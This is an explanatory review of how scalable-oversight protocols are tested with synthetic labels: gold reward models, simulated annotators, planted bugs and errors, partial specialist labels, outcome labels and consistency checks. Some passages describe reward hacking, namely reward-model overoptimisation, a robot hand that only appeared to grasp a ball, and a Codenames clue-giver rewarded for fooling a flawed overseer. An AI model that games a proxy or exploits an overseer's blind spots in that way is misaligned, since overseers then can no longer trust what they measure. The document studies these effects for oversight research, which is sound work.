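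They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

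best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The gold score starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when d = α/2β = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 would lower the gold score to 1.16, although the proxy score would be higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

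Random noise in the proxy can't explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance. An answer 2 points above average on the proxy is then expected to be 1 point above average on the gold score, so selecting harder raises the gold score less than the proxy score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy saw in training. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

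The proxy acts as a weak judge, so the same set-up can test whether a protocol helps a weak judge recover a known target, and how much optimisation against the judge is possible before the result gets worse. It can't show whether the target is worth recovering. Gao and colleagues give this as their main limitation, since people's labels can also differ from what they want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold reward model can't be fooled like that, because whatever it prefers is correct by definition. They also warn that their curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

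Other researchers have varied this design. They usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods that use no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to a reference answer as the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic.

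*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) works out how the number of comparisons limits the gain from optimising against a proxy. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the optimiser, the best achievable gold score grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K is well above log M, the comparisons hold no more useful information, and further optimisation risks fitting the proxy's mistakes. By this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best possible gain by only about 40%. √(log M) fitted the peak scores far better than M or √M did. It also fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies, but the two were hardly distinguishable for the smallest.

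### Adding noise and variety

A gold reward model is perfectly consistent, unlike any person. Aouad and colleagues therefore repeated part of their experiment with noisy labels, choosing each one at random with probabilities that depended on the gap between the two gold scores. With no gap, either answer was equally likely to be preferred. The label favored the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time with a gap of 1, and 95% of the time with a gap of 3. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels, yet the gains followed nearly the same curve. This fits their theory, in which independent errors average out over enough comparisons. They leave tests with real human preferences to future work.

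Noise matters more if the experimenter wants to reproduce results obtained with people. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated annotators from 13 combinations of OpenAI models and prompts, and reversed 25% of their choices at random. They compared this pool with crowdworkers and with a single GPT-4 prompt. The table shows how often each kind of annotator disagreed with the majority of three of its own verdicts, and how often people preferred a model trained on that annotator's feedback to a reference model, OpenAI's Davinci003. Before this training, people preferred the model to Davinci003 44% of the time.

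| Annotator | Error against its own majority | Overoptimisation | Preferred to the reference after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| Simulated pool with random reversals | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

The single prompt agreed with people about as often as a held-out person did, but it would have led a researcher to conclude that optimisation can safely continue much longer than it can. The noisy pool reproduced the downturn from over-optimisation but trained a worse model, so a faithful simulation of human feedback is not necessarily a good source of feedback.

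Dubois and colleagues also checked whether simulation ranks training methods as people do. The rank correlation was 0.98 over all the systems and 0.94 over those they had trained themselves. These correlations are high partly because the systems differ so much, with preference rates from 7% to 70%. Simulation could still reverse the order of closely matched systems. People preferred the best model trained by reinforcement learning to ChatGPT by 2 points, but ChatGPT won by 15 points in simulation. Oversight protocols often differ by only a few points, so a simulation this accurate could easily rank two of them in the wrong order.

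The crowdworkers and the simulated annotators both preferred longer answers. Picking the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. The simulation therefore matched the crowdworkers, including in one of their probable weaknesses, but a comparison with crowdworkers cannot establish more than that.

Reversing labels at random is a common way to imitate human noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses it to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". But real disagreement is spread unevenly over items and doesn't always cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent annotators lean in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6%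 of prompts. A protocol that works with random reversals may work poorly with annotators like these.

With a pool of different AI models, disagreements may fall more often on the items that divide people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models disagreed with one another much more about texts that also divided human coders. But the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that AI judgments understate human disagreement, and that simulated people's responses depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of model. Describing the simulated person in more detail doesn't necessarily help. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a study of design preferences, featureless personas produced nearly the same preferences as detailed ones modelled on the real participants.

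### A flawed overseer and a reference overseer

An experimenter can give a simulated overseer one known weakness, rather than imitate a whole person, and test whether a protocol makes up for it. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model is given six good words and four bad ones and produces a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed.

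Suppose the clue is "ocean" and the most similar words, in order, are wave, ship, shark, island and salt. If shark is a bad word, the true score is 2. The overseer, another program, estimates the score by comparing pairs of words. A negligent overseer ignores some of the bad words. If it ignores shark, and the next bad word comes after salt, it scores the clue 4.

The researchers tested three protocols. The last column of the table gives the clue-giver's average true score when it trained with a flawless overseer.

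| Protocol | What the overseer does | Comparisons per clue | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | Counts the good words that beat every bad word | 8.96 | about 3.3 |
| Consultancy | Checks the words that the clue-giver says it is aiming at | 4.52 | about 3.1 |
| Critiques | Checks a second model's claims that a bad word will come first | 2.25 | about 2.95 |

With critiques, the second model can point out that shark comes before island, and the overseer only has to compare those two words with the clue, so its habit of ignoring bad words no longer matters. Consultancy helps an overseer that is careless about good words, but not one that ignores bad words. Neither protocol helps an overseer that misjudges how similar two words are.

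Training a model once and finding no cheating is weak evidence that a protocol is safe, because the model may simply not have found the loophole. The researchers therefore rewarded the clue-giver for fooling the overseer:

reward = overseer's score + α × (overseer's score − reference overseer's score)

The reference overseer has no flaw, and α sets the strength of the incentive. Without the incentive (α = 0), the misleading clue "ocean" earns 4, the same as an honest clue that really would get four words. With α = 0.375, "ocean" earns 4 + 0.375 × 2 = 4.75, while the honest clue still earns 4.

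In one experiment with direct scoring, the overseer ignored one bad word in four. An incentive of 0.375 cut the true score by about 0.65 words, while the overseer's score fell by only about 0.05. Consultancy was harder to exploit. Even with an overseer that ignored two bad words and an incentive of 0.75, the true score fell by only about 0.3. Even without the incentive, when a protocol did not cover the overseer's flaw, the true score tended to level off during training while the overseer's score kept rising. With the incentive, the true score rose at first and then fell.

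With the reference overseer, the experimenter can separate real improvement from exploitation at every step, which no panel of experts could do for thousands of clues. However, the code guarantees that the protocols succeed against the flaws they were meant to cover. The overseer never performs the step it would get wrong, so the researchers could stop those training runs as soon as they had confirmed that they were identical to runs with a flawless overseer. The experiment is more informative about how much pressure it takes to exploit the remaining flaws. It does not test whether a protocol can work around people's weaknesses in the same way, and the researchers single out biases in people's final judgments as an important subject for further study. An error that every overseer makes would be especially hard to fix, because the protocol would have to reward the model for correcting it.

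### Bugs inserted into code

Planted errors let experimenters test people and AI critics on realistic work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other reviewers, human or AI, then critiqued the code, and contractors judged whether each critique mentioned the bug.

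Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but they agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug. Planting the error made part of a subjective task more clear-cut.

Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, both caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues also tested natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural ones.

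Training mostly on inserted bugs also shaped what the critic looked for. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without an extra search procedure that produced longer critiques, it could be less thorough on natural bugs than ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had received more training. A version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training did worse than CriticGPT on both inserted and natural bugs.

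The natural bugs were also atypical. Because a person had already caught every one, they were easier to find and less severe than the inserted bugs. Neither set contains the natural errors that nobody notices, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant to catch. McAleese and colleagues came closer by running the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to answers rated flawless only 6% of the time. This suggests that the critic finds real errors that people miss, although some contractors may have been persuaded by a confident critique of a good answer.

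In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues used natural errors that could be checked against an answer key. They paired ChatGPT's solutions to hard programming problems so that one solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve these problems and the critic had only one attempt to assess each solution. Still, this is the most direct test in their paper of whether critiques help people judge natural errors that are hard to see.

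Planting an error in every item also hides false alarms. Suppose a critic reports a serious bug in 90% of programs that have one and in 40% of programs that don't. If every test program contains a planted bug, the critic scores 90%. On 1,000 ordinary programs, 50 of them with a serious bug, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 380 false ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be right. McAleese and colleagues did ask contractors about invented problems, and found that the models invented many more than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT's critiques invented fewer than the models alone.

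### Planted errors that match the natural ones

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted errors that resemble real ones can teach models to correct their own mistakes. They studied the mistakes that small language models make in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku, wrote a program that produced similar mistakes, and inserted them into worked solutions. They then trained models to notice and correct the inserted errors.

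On multiplication, the program's errors closely matched the natural ones. When Wu and colleagues collected 100 mistakes from each of three models and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each solution, at least 95% of the natural mistakes appeared among them, digit for digit. Yet the trained models were usually much worse at noticing natural errors:

| Model and task | Noticed inserted errors | Noticed natural errors |
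|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, the model corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. Wu and colleagues think this is because a model makes a natural mistake at a point where that mistake looks right to it, while the program inserts errors at random points. The models were very small, and the errors they missed were typical of models like them, so a different reviewer might do better. But the result shows that even copying the exact errors doesn't guarantee a realistic test.

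Designers of planted errors often can't reproduce every type of real error. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) classified the errors in 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei, then planted errors of seven types in other articles by replacing single words and numbers. These types account for 173 of the 234 corrections. The other 61 include 30 errors that no single replacement could produce, such as a report that the authorities had imposed sanctions on Deloitte when in fact they had criticised KPMG. Even on the planted errors, GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of only 52%.

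Iwamoto and colleagues also compared the newspaper errors with 620 false statements by AI models. Three types of error, such as mistaken units and a wrong number of digits, made up 49 of the 234 newspaper corrections but appeared only once among the models' errors. So errors that closely imitate human mistakes may be a poor test for people who supervise AI.

Having a model plant the errors is cheaper, but models tend to plant errors that are easy to make. For *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, a language model identified a paper's main claims and altered the text to undermine one of them. In early trials it often produced superficial or stylistic mistakes, and the researchers had to instruct it to make conceptual errors that fit the surrounding text.

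### Flawed solutions and wrong answers

A judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, so an experimenter needs a label for the error itself as well as for the verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides both in five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, among other subjects. The flaws come from different sources, as three of the datasets show. The table gives the best model's score on each task, and the F1 is for identifying correct solutions.

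| Dataset | Where the flaws come from | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Models' own mistakes on medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Experts who wrote flawed solutions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Flawed solutions written by a model | 0.87 | 87% |

The natural errors in the first row were not clearly harder or easier to find than the constructed ones, but the subjects differ too, so we can't tell from the table whether results on one kind of error apply to the other. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their errors may differ from those of a deceptive model or a model trained to win debates.

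Planting an error in a solution guarantees that the label "flawed" is correct, but the label for the error's location still depends partly on judgment. Recchia and colleagues gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each GPQA question and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's 78.5% of the time.

The hardest task used arguments that reach the right verdict about a piece of code for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in the argument 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the human baseline. An oversight experiment that scored only verdicts would have counted all of these arguments as successes.

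Planted wrong answers can also fail because nobody defends them well. Researchers at New York University asked people who couldn't program to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, the correct one or one made up by GPT-4. Either two AI models debated the question or a single consultant argued for one output. Running the code settled which label was correct. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. On easy questions the models argued too weakly for the wrong answer, and on hard ones they made mistakes on both sides. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at deception.

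Non-programmers did well even with a single consultant who was wrong half the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the test was invalid, because a test can't show that debate helps if the liars convince nobody. The same check is useful in other experiments. If judges already resist the planted errors without the protocol, their success with it is little evidence of how they would handle errors from a capable and dishonest model.

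### When one family of models plays every part

Experiments with simulated people often use closely related AI models as the judge, the debaters and the simulated human. Related models may make the same mistakes, which would inflate the judge's score. Suppose a simulated human and two judges each match real experts on 80 of 100 pairs of proposals. The first judge comes from the same model family as the simulated human and shares 15 of its 20 mistakes. The second judge's mistakes are independent of the simulated human's. Scored against the simulated human, the first judge gets 90% (75 pairs where both are right and 15 where both are wrong) and the second gets 68%, although both match the real experts equally often.

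A debater from the same family makes this worse. Arguments that appeal to the family's habits will move the judge towards the simulated human's answer, whether or not they would move a person the same way. Debate would appear to work, and repeating the experiment would not reveal that the improvement came from shared tastes.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang and colleagues) lists a preference for text from the judge's own model family among the known biases of AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats a similar bias towards a model's own output as relevant to AI judges of debates. In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated annotators were OpenAI models. They preferred GPT-4's answers to the reference 79% of the time, compared with 70% for people, and ChatGPT's answers 61% of the time, compared with 53% for people. But they preferred an older OpenAI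 model's answers less often than people did, so family preference is only one possible explanation. In *FindTheFlaws*, a Claude model decided whether other models, including Claude models, had named the right error. OpenAI's o3 still led on most of the datasets, which suggests that any favouritism was not decisive there.

Using several AI judges does not remove an error they share. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) averages the verdicts of a jury of models, but notes that its guarantee assumes uncorrelated errors and that real AI judges may fail together. Giving the models human personas may not help much either. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) matched a simulated person to each participant in online debates and showed it exactly what the participant had seen, but the simulations still had difficulty reproducing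 how the participants changed their minds.

Gao and colleagues suspected in 2022 that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to people. Their gold model and all their proxies were built on GPT-3. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family. This is a better design, although models from different companies are still trained on much of the same text. An experimenter can go further by repeating the experiment with gold models from two families. If a protocol helps only when the judge and the gold model are related, it has probably taught the judge preferences specific to that family. If it helps with both gold models, the experimenter still needs people to judge some of the items on which the protocol changed the verdict.

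## Evaluation without an expert's verdict

With synthetic labels, people still have to check at some point that the artificial target resembles the real one. On some questions, nobody can do that alone. For example, a patient's symptoms might come from the heart, the lungs, the blood or the nerves, and a specialist in one of these fields may know too little about the others to identify the cause. An experimenter can instead ask each specialist only which answers they can rule out, wait for events to show which answer was right, or look for contradictions among the answers.

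### Ruling out one option

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* estimates a system's accuracy using specialists who can only say whether the answer lies in their own field. Each question has K options, each with its own specialist. The experimenter picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. A yes gives a full label, while a no gives a partial label that excludes one wrong option. Because the choice is random, the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

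Let A be the system's accuracy. When the system is right, it never picks the excluded option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist excluded that particular one is 1/(K − 1). So:

rate of picking the excluded option = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1) × rate

If there are four options and the system picks the excluded one 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. The experimenter can calculate this without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

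Partial labels carry less information than full ones. If A is the accuracy and K is the number of options, the variance of the accuracy estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n with n partial labels, compared with A(1 − A)/n with n full labels. Matching the precision of full labels therefore takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many partial labels. For four options and 70% accuracy, that is 3.9 times as many, and 100 partial labels give a standard error of 9 points, compared with 4.6 for 100 full labels.

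Estimates from partial labels become much less precise as the number of options grows and the system gets weaker. In one test, a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Its estimated accuracy was 19% with full labels (standard error 7 percentage points) and 11% with partial labels (standard error 16 points), even though there were 15 times as many partial labels.

Partial labels also save specialists little time. Suppose an experimenter can collect 400 specialist answers on four-option questions that the system gets right 70% of the time. Asking one specialist about one option on each of 400 questions yields about 100 full labels and 300 partial ones, which together estimate the system's accuracy with a standard error of 3.4 points. The experimenter could instead ask about the options of each question in turn until one specialist says yes or three have said no. That takes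 2.25 answers per question on average, so 400 answers fully label 178 questions and give the same standard error. Partial labels do slightly better if the system's accuracy is above 70% and slightly worse if it is below. They are mainly useful when each question can go to only one specialist.

The formula depends on choosing the specialist at random. If the pool has no neurologist, nobody rules out neurological causes, so a system that chose one every time it was wrong would never pick an excluded option and would score 100%. Specialists' mistakes also affect the score. If each wrongly rejects the right answer 5% of the time when it lies in their field, a perfect system scores about 95%.

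The researchers tested all this by generating partial labels from existing answer keys, including GPQA's. Their tests confirm the mathematics, but they can't show how reliably real specialists rule things out. The researchers also used partial labels to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining AI models, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. (They tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better.)

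The same formula would work for a judge in an oversight experiment. If a judge picks the excluded option 14% of the time alone and 10% of the time after a debate, accuracy has risen from 58% to 70%. If the two conditions use different questions, detecting that gain four times in five would take about 1,030 questions per condition, compared with about 250 with full labels. But the researchers scored only AI systems, not judges with and without a protocol. Most oversight experiments also give the judge only two options, and an expert who rules out one of two has given a full verdict. Open-ended work has no list of options. The researchers suggest that people can sometimes create one. For example, the engineers responsible for each part of a product can say whether a bug comes from their part. It is hard to see how to do this for the merits of a research proposal.

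### Citations and later papers

Labels can also come from events, as when Wen and colleagues compared researchers' votes with benchmark results. For research proposals, the experimenter has to decide which event determines the label.

*TastyBench* took 38 papers from early 2024 that proposed better reinforcement learning methods for language models, fitted a straight line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months, and ranked the papers by slope. AI models then tried to predict the ranking by comparing short summaries of the papers' core ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally poorly. When Gemini could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. No human researchers took the test, so nobody knows whether they would have done better. With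 only 38 papers, a model with no insight would get a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2 nearly a quarter of the time.

Citations measure attention, which depends only partly on merit. A sound paper on an unfashionable problem may get few citations, and a flawed paper may get many from later papers that correct it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines a paper's potential impact as its expected citations over all future years. Nobody can observe that total, so experimenters have to use an early count instead.

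In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) evaluate AI-written research proposals against papers that researchers later published. They had agents built on six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature in four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. A language model then checked whether each proposal had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan as papers from January to August 2026. Rare matches, such as a shared approach, counted for more than common ones.

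Human researchers seldom match one another either. In machine learning systems, only 4% of the 2026 papers had an approach that matched that of any of the papers most similar to them. Zhong and colleagues therefore scored the 2026 papers against one another and treated the result as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level on the literature they cited and 18% on their ideas. Part of this gap may exist because the agents had less information, since a paper from August could build on one from January that the agents could not access.

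A proposal with no human counterpart could be a bad idea or a good one that nobody has had yet. To find out which, Zhong and colleagues had eleven expert reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told the source of each. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and 50 for expected success, compared with 49 and 71 for the papers. Proposals with no human counterpart trailed the papers by 26 points on expected success, while the other proposals trailed by 15. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas, not overlooked ones. That may be right, but the reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so the blinding only partly worked. Reviewers might also expect less of any unfamiliar idea.

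Which model came out best depended heavily on the kind of label. Proposals by Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating from the reviewers, 23. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got the highest rating of the six models, 47. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance alone. Matching future papers seems to measure how well a model predicts what a field will do, which is different from how good its ideas are.

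### Results of experiments

*TasteVal* scores finished machine learning systems on hidden test data, an outcome that leaves less room for argument. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for its eight tasks, at least two per task, and used the best attempt at each task as the human baseline. Every person and model had 40 hours of computing time on one chip. To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn measure how soon the stronger run reached the weaker run's final score. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. The interval around Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is so wide because 2.3 is an average over tasks whose multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude.

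Labels like these are expensive. Designing and building a task took about 30 hours, and each expert attempt cost about $9,100 on average, including pay and computing time.

Outcomes are also noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with fresh random seeds. They estimate that someone who knew each experiment's average result would still mispredict a single run by about 0.21 times the typical change from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61. This noise limits how well any judge can predict an outcome, just as it does with expert labels.

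On the safety benchmark *TASTE*, most models predicted researchers' preferences at close to chance, and the best model did much worse than the researchers themselves. These scores are not enough to conclude that the models have good research judgment and that the experts' preferences are at fault.

The choice of models doesn't explain the contrast. Opus 5 was near chance on *TASTE*, yet on four of the *TasteVal* tasks its multiplier was 1.12 (95% interval 0.64 to 1.85), about level with the best experts. Random label errors don't explain it either. If 20% of the labels in *TASTE* were wrong at random, a judge who picked the better proposal 80% of the time would still score 68%. For such a judge to fall to 50%, the researchers' preferences would have to be unrelated to which proposal was better. That is possible, since the majority votes that Wen and colleagues collected did no better than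 chance, but their sample was small and difficult.

The evidence that the task matters is more direct. A model in *TasteVal* proposes an experiment, sees how well it scored on validation data, and tries again. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring rule and the validation scores from the model but still used the hidden test score as the label. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Models could still make up their own tests, and did in almost every run, whereas a model judging proposals for *TASTE* can't test anything.

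The task therefore probably accounts for a good part of the difference, but nobody can say how much is due to the label. To find out, someone would have to carry out the proposals in *TASTE* and score the same model verdicts against the results. At four months for each of the benchmark's 50 proposals, this would take one person about 17 years, and someone would still have to judge which results did more for safety.

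Outcome labels for a judge are much easier to get from experiments that have already been run. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from *TasteVal*, with the earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict each score. The models have closed about half of the gap between always guessing no change and the best accuracy that noise allows. An oversight experiment could have two models debate which of two such experiments scored higher, let the judge choose, and check the choice against the recorded scores. None of *TastyBench*, *IdeaTaste* and *TasteVal* did this or compared a judge's verdicts with and without a protocol. The experiments would have to be newer than the models' training data, or the models might remember the results. Even then, success would show only that debate helps a judge predict results that arrive within hours, and not whether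 it helps with safety proposals whose value takes years to become clear.

### Contradictions among the answers

An experimenter with no expert and no known outcome can still check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds tests on relations like this, which must hold whatever the right answers are.

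Fluri and colleagues' clearest case is chess, because programs play it so well that no person can reliably judge whether their evaluations are right. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions and had the program Leela Chess Zero evaluate each one in several orientations, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of positions. A targeted search for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

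Language models contradicted themselves much more often. In 11% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 refused bail but approved it when the same person had a worse criminal record.

ACCoRD, one of the three parts of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies this approach to philosophical and similar questions. Cooper and colleagues ask separate copies of a model for probabilities or preference orderings and check whether the answers are compatible. For instance, the probability of A and B together can't exceed the probability of A. AI models generated nearly 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types, but only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved count towards the index. A perfectly consistent model scores 100. Expert disagreement lowers the highest achievable score on the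 rated arguments in LMCA but not on ACCoRD, although people still have to confirm that each constraint follows.

If a model assigns a 30% chance to A and a 40% chance to A and B both happening, at least one of the numbers is wrong, but the numbers alone don't show which. Forecasters can prove that contradictory probabilities reduce accuracy. Suppose only two parties can win an election and a model gives each a 60% chance. Whichever wins, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, while two forecasts of 50% would have given 0.50. The improvement is guaranteed but tiny, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) likewise found only a minimal gain in accuracy from adjusting forecasts just enough to make them consistent.

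The proof works only if the rule is correct. Nobody seriously disputes the rule about A and B, but rules about how people should choose are more debatable. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which tests the decisions of language models, stresses that this kind of evaluation measures conformity to a stated standard, not outcomes.

Answers can pass the checks and still be false. Someone who picks one possible history of the world and gives probability 1 to everything that happens in it and 0 to everything else will never break a law of probability, but may be wrong about almost everything. A physicist in 1880 who believed in the luminiferous aether and everything that followed from it would also have passed every check. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass many of them, including the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation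 add up to 1 and the rule that rewording a question shouldn't change the answer.

Consistency may still indicate accuracy in practice. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions whose answers were already known. Forecasters that broke a rule about conditional probabilities less often tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The correlations were lower for the rule about opposites, at 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

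The link between consistency and accuracy weakens when a system is adjusted to be more consistent. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions, and the forecaster became more consistent on the rules they had used, but it did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question along with its opposite. Serious violations of the rule for opposites fell from 11% to 3%, but violations of the rule for rewording rose from 12.5% to 17%. A protocol that trained judges to avoid contradictions could likewise raise their consistency scores without improving their verdicts.

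The natural check on a judge who compares research proposals is to look for cycles, in which the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If one proposal really is better in each pair, every cycle contains at least one wrong verdict. A judge whose verdicts form cycles in 10% of separate groups of three has therefore got at least one verdict in 30 wrong, and can be at most 96.7% accurate. This bound is very loose, because a judge who tosses a coin produces cycles in 25% of groups, which proves only that the judge is at most 91.7% accurate.

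A drop in consistency doesn't prove harm, either. Suppose a judge always picks the cheaper proposal, and cost has nothing to do with quality. The judge is right 50% of the time and never produces a cycle. After reading debates, it is right on 80% of pairs and makes its mistakes at random, so it now produces cycles in 16% of groups of three. An experimenter who scored the debates by consistency alone would report that they had made the judge worse. Fluri, Paleka, Cooper and their colleagues all used consistency to test models answering on their own, not to score a judge under an oversight protocol.
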